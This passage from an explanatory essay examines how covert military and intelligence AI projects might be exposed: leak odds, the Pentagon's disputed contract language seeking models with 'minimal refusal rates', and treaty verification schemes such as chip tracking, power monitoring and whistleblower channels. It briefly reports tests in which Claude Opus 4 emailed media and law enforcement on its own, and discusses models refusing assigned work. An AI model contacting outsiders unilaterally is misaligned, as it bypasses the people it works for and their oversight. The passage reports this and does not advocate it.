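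The model still helps show how much secrecy a small program can expect. The classified targeting tool in the earlier table had an invented q of 0.1. In Grimes's model, about 2,600 people could keep a secret for ten years at that risk. The tool's managers would do better to reveal it if the risk reached 71 percent, but about 32,000 people would have to know for that to happen, far more than a targeting program is likely to tell.

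### When software replaces the staff

The officers who described Lavender and the insiders who exposed Unit 8200's phone archive had worked with those systems or known people who had. An agency that gave the same work to AI agents would need fewer people with that knowledge.

If an agency replaced all but 100 of the 3,000 analysts running a surveillance program with software, the chance of a leak within ten years would fall from about 11 percent to 0.4 percent at Grimes's lowest rate. The actual drop could be larger, because managers would presumably keep the people they trusted most.

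There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. The people who remain would know more than an ordinary analyst. Pasechnik and Alibek were senior managers, and each could describe a whole organization. AI agents also leave records of what they do, and one person can copy a record of millions of decisions in an afternoon. Snowden's documents did more damage to the NSA than his testimony alone would have.

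Agents can also leave traces by accident, such as the test file on the Medicare server, though a military program on an isolated network would be less likely to.

The software might also refuse to do the work. In 2018, nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed for classified work, according to Bloomberg. A model trained to refuse some requests can have a similar effect. Some models have gone further in tests. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the media and law enforcement in staged scenarios that involved serious wrongdoing by users and instructions to act boldly. A model on a classified network could not contact a reporter, so its refusals would matter more than any attempt to report wrongdoing. But the customer can ask for a model that seldom refuses.

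### The Pentagon's contracts

The public learned through a lawsuit that the Pentagon had asked for such a model. Biddle reported on September 8, 2026, that The Intercept had obtained more than 400 pages about the military's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site had sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents came out about 14 months after the four companies signed the original contracts in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million.

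The contracts cover prototypes for "warfighting," intelligence, logistics and decision-making. Under them, the Pentagon could brief the companies on its operations and the threats it faced, and the companies would advise it on strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products.

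OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, which extended its work to classified networks, lets the company place engineers with combat commands. Those engineers would be in a good position to notice a prohibited use but would not be free to report it publicly. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

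The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract version, numbered P00003, that became the subject of a dispute. This version would have OpenAI test and refine "Mission Models," defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates."

OpenAI says that the document was an early Pentagon draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not include it. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

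There are reasons to doubt that account. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. Another document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow.

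In OpenAI's favor, its denial is specific, and the release of the signed contract could disprove it. A draft and a final version could share a number, and agencies do make mistakes when they process hundreds of pages. The Intercept also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had produced the final text when the article appeared. The February 27 version keeps the same heading, and the government blacked out everything under it.

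OpenAI itself attributes the wording to the Pentagon, so the request is not in dispute, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it. Using a model that refuses less is not in itself prohibited. For example, the public version of ChatGPT declined to help The Intercept rank targets for drone strikes, which military planners do lawfully. The clause would matter if the same setting also removed refusals that protect civilians, and the released text does not specify which requests the Pentagon meant.

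Outsiders have only summaries of the agreement, not the signed text. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a limit on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that a ban covering only intentional surveillance would let the military call a violation an accident. In July, before the lawsuit produced its papers, Warren (2026) complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the department had published no meaningful information on contractual guardrails.

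Lawsuits like this work only against governments that have a disclosure law, and the plaintiff must already know what to ask for. The Intercept knew about the contracts because the Pentagon had announced them. Other plaintiffs have sued the Defense Department and the NSA for records of how they use AI, according to *Parties* in Mealey's. Contracts also show what an agency bought but not what it did with it. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the military was using Anthropic's Claude to identify targets in Iran, and that story, like most reports of specific operations, did not come from contract papers. When Bloomberg later asked Anthropic's chief executive whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

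### Looking for covert projects

Several researchers have tried to design ways to find hidden AI work without waiting for a leak. The most detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI that would outperform people at everything. An international halt would need a way to catch governments that cheat.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, eight of them aimed at covert projects. Whistleblowers come first. Scher suggests secure, anonymous channels and asylum for informants and their families. Payment could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. These measures would change the risks and rewards that decided the earlier cases,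 and would give an official with Tamm's doubts an alternative to calling from a pay phone.

Intelligence agencies could look for the people and money behind a project. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance the most capable models. A country that quietly hired hundreds of them, or rented large numbers of chips through a shell company, might attract notice. A halt in publication can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

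Electricity use can also help reveal where chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining power monitoring with supply-chain records, intelligence and inspections to locate them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers it more reliable to track chips from the factory than to search for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and a single training run can be spread across several ordinary-looking sites. Such a system would first have to recover the many chips already smuggled into China.

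Inspectors could then visit a suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any facility in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. An accuser would have to explain its suspicion, perhaps exposing a source, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing.

Visits to Biopreparat suggest that inspections can work when an insider has already told inspectors where to look. In January 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, American and British experts toured four of its sites. Their hosts had removed equipment, and during the visits they wasted time and gave false explanations. But a technician at one institute told a British inspector that the laboratory worked with smallpox, a virus that the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow. The experts left convinced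 that the program was offensive, but the Soviet Union continued to deny it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checking, so that one can catch what another misses. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. States could start using these three soon, but the paper calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The hardware layers still need years of work before they could withstand a determined government.

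### Why a use is harder to find than a training run

Baker and colleagues limit their plan to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. This covers training frontier models and using them on a massive scale, but leaves out most of the prohibited uses that armies and spy agencies would want to hide.

The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues shows why. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their theoretical speed, they would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations. A government that wanted to cheat would need far more chips, and 100,000 of them would draw roughly 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes.

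Suppose an intelligence agency downloads an existing model and uses it to process 750 words a day about each of 5 million people. That is about 5 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day, or 58,000 a second. If one H100 can process 5,000 tokens a second with a mid-sized model, which is plausible, 12 chips could do the work. They would draw about as much power as 14 homes and stay under the 16-chip limit. A drone that chooses its own targets needs only a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

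| Method | Large secret training run | Forbidden use of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Useful, since many specialists must know | Useful, but fewer people may know |
| Intelligence on money and hiring | Useful, since chips and experts are expensive | Weak, since the cost can vanish into an ordinary budget |
| Power monitoring | Useful for big sites, weaker if the work is spread out | Almost useless |
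| Chip tracking | Useful if it covers nearly all chips | Weak, since older or legally owned chips are enough |
| Challenge inspections | Useful once someone knows the site | Weak, since staff can delete or alter software before a visit |
| Monitoring of requests to a model | Beside the point | Useful only where the model stays in a data center that inspectors can watch |

Even research on better models can be hard to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop, a cluster size Scher calls "effectively undetectable."

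Using a model leaves other traces. The surveillance agency in the example needs text about 5 million people, so it must get data from phone companies or websites and store it somewhere, as Unit 8200 did on Microsoft's servers. An autonomous weapon leaves wreckage, like the drone that Ukrainian specialists examined in Zaporizhzhia. Inspectors looking for prohibited uses would probably find more by tracing data and examining wreckage than by counting chips.

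Scher and Thiergart propose training AI models to refuse work that breaks an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, though perhaps not for much more capable ones. Anyone with a copy of a downloadable model can train the refusals away, so this would work only for models whose developers keep control of them. A government would also have to accept software that might refuse an order, and the Pentagon has been negotiating for the opposite.
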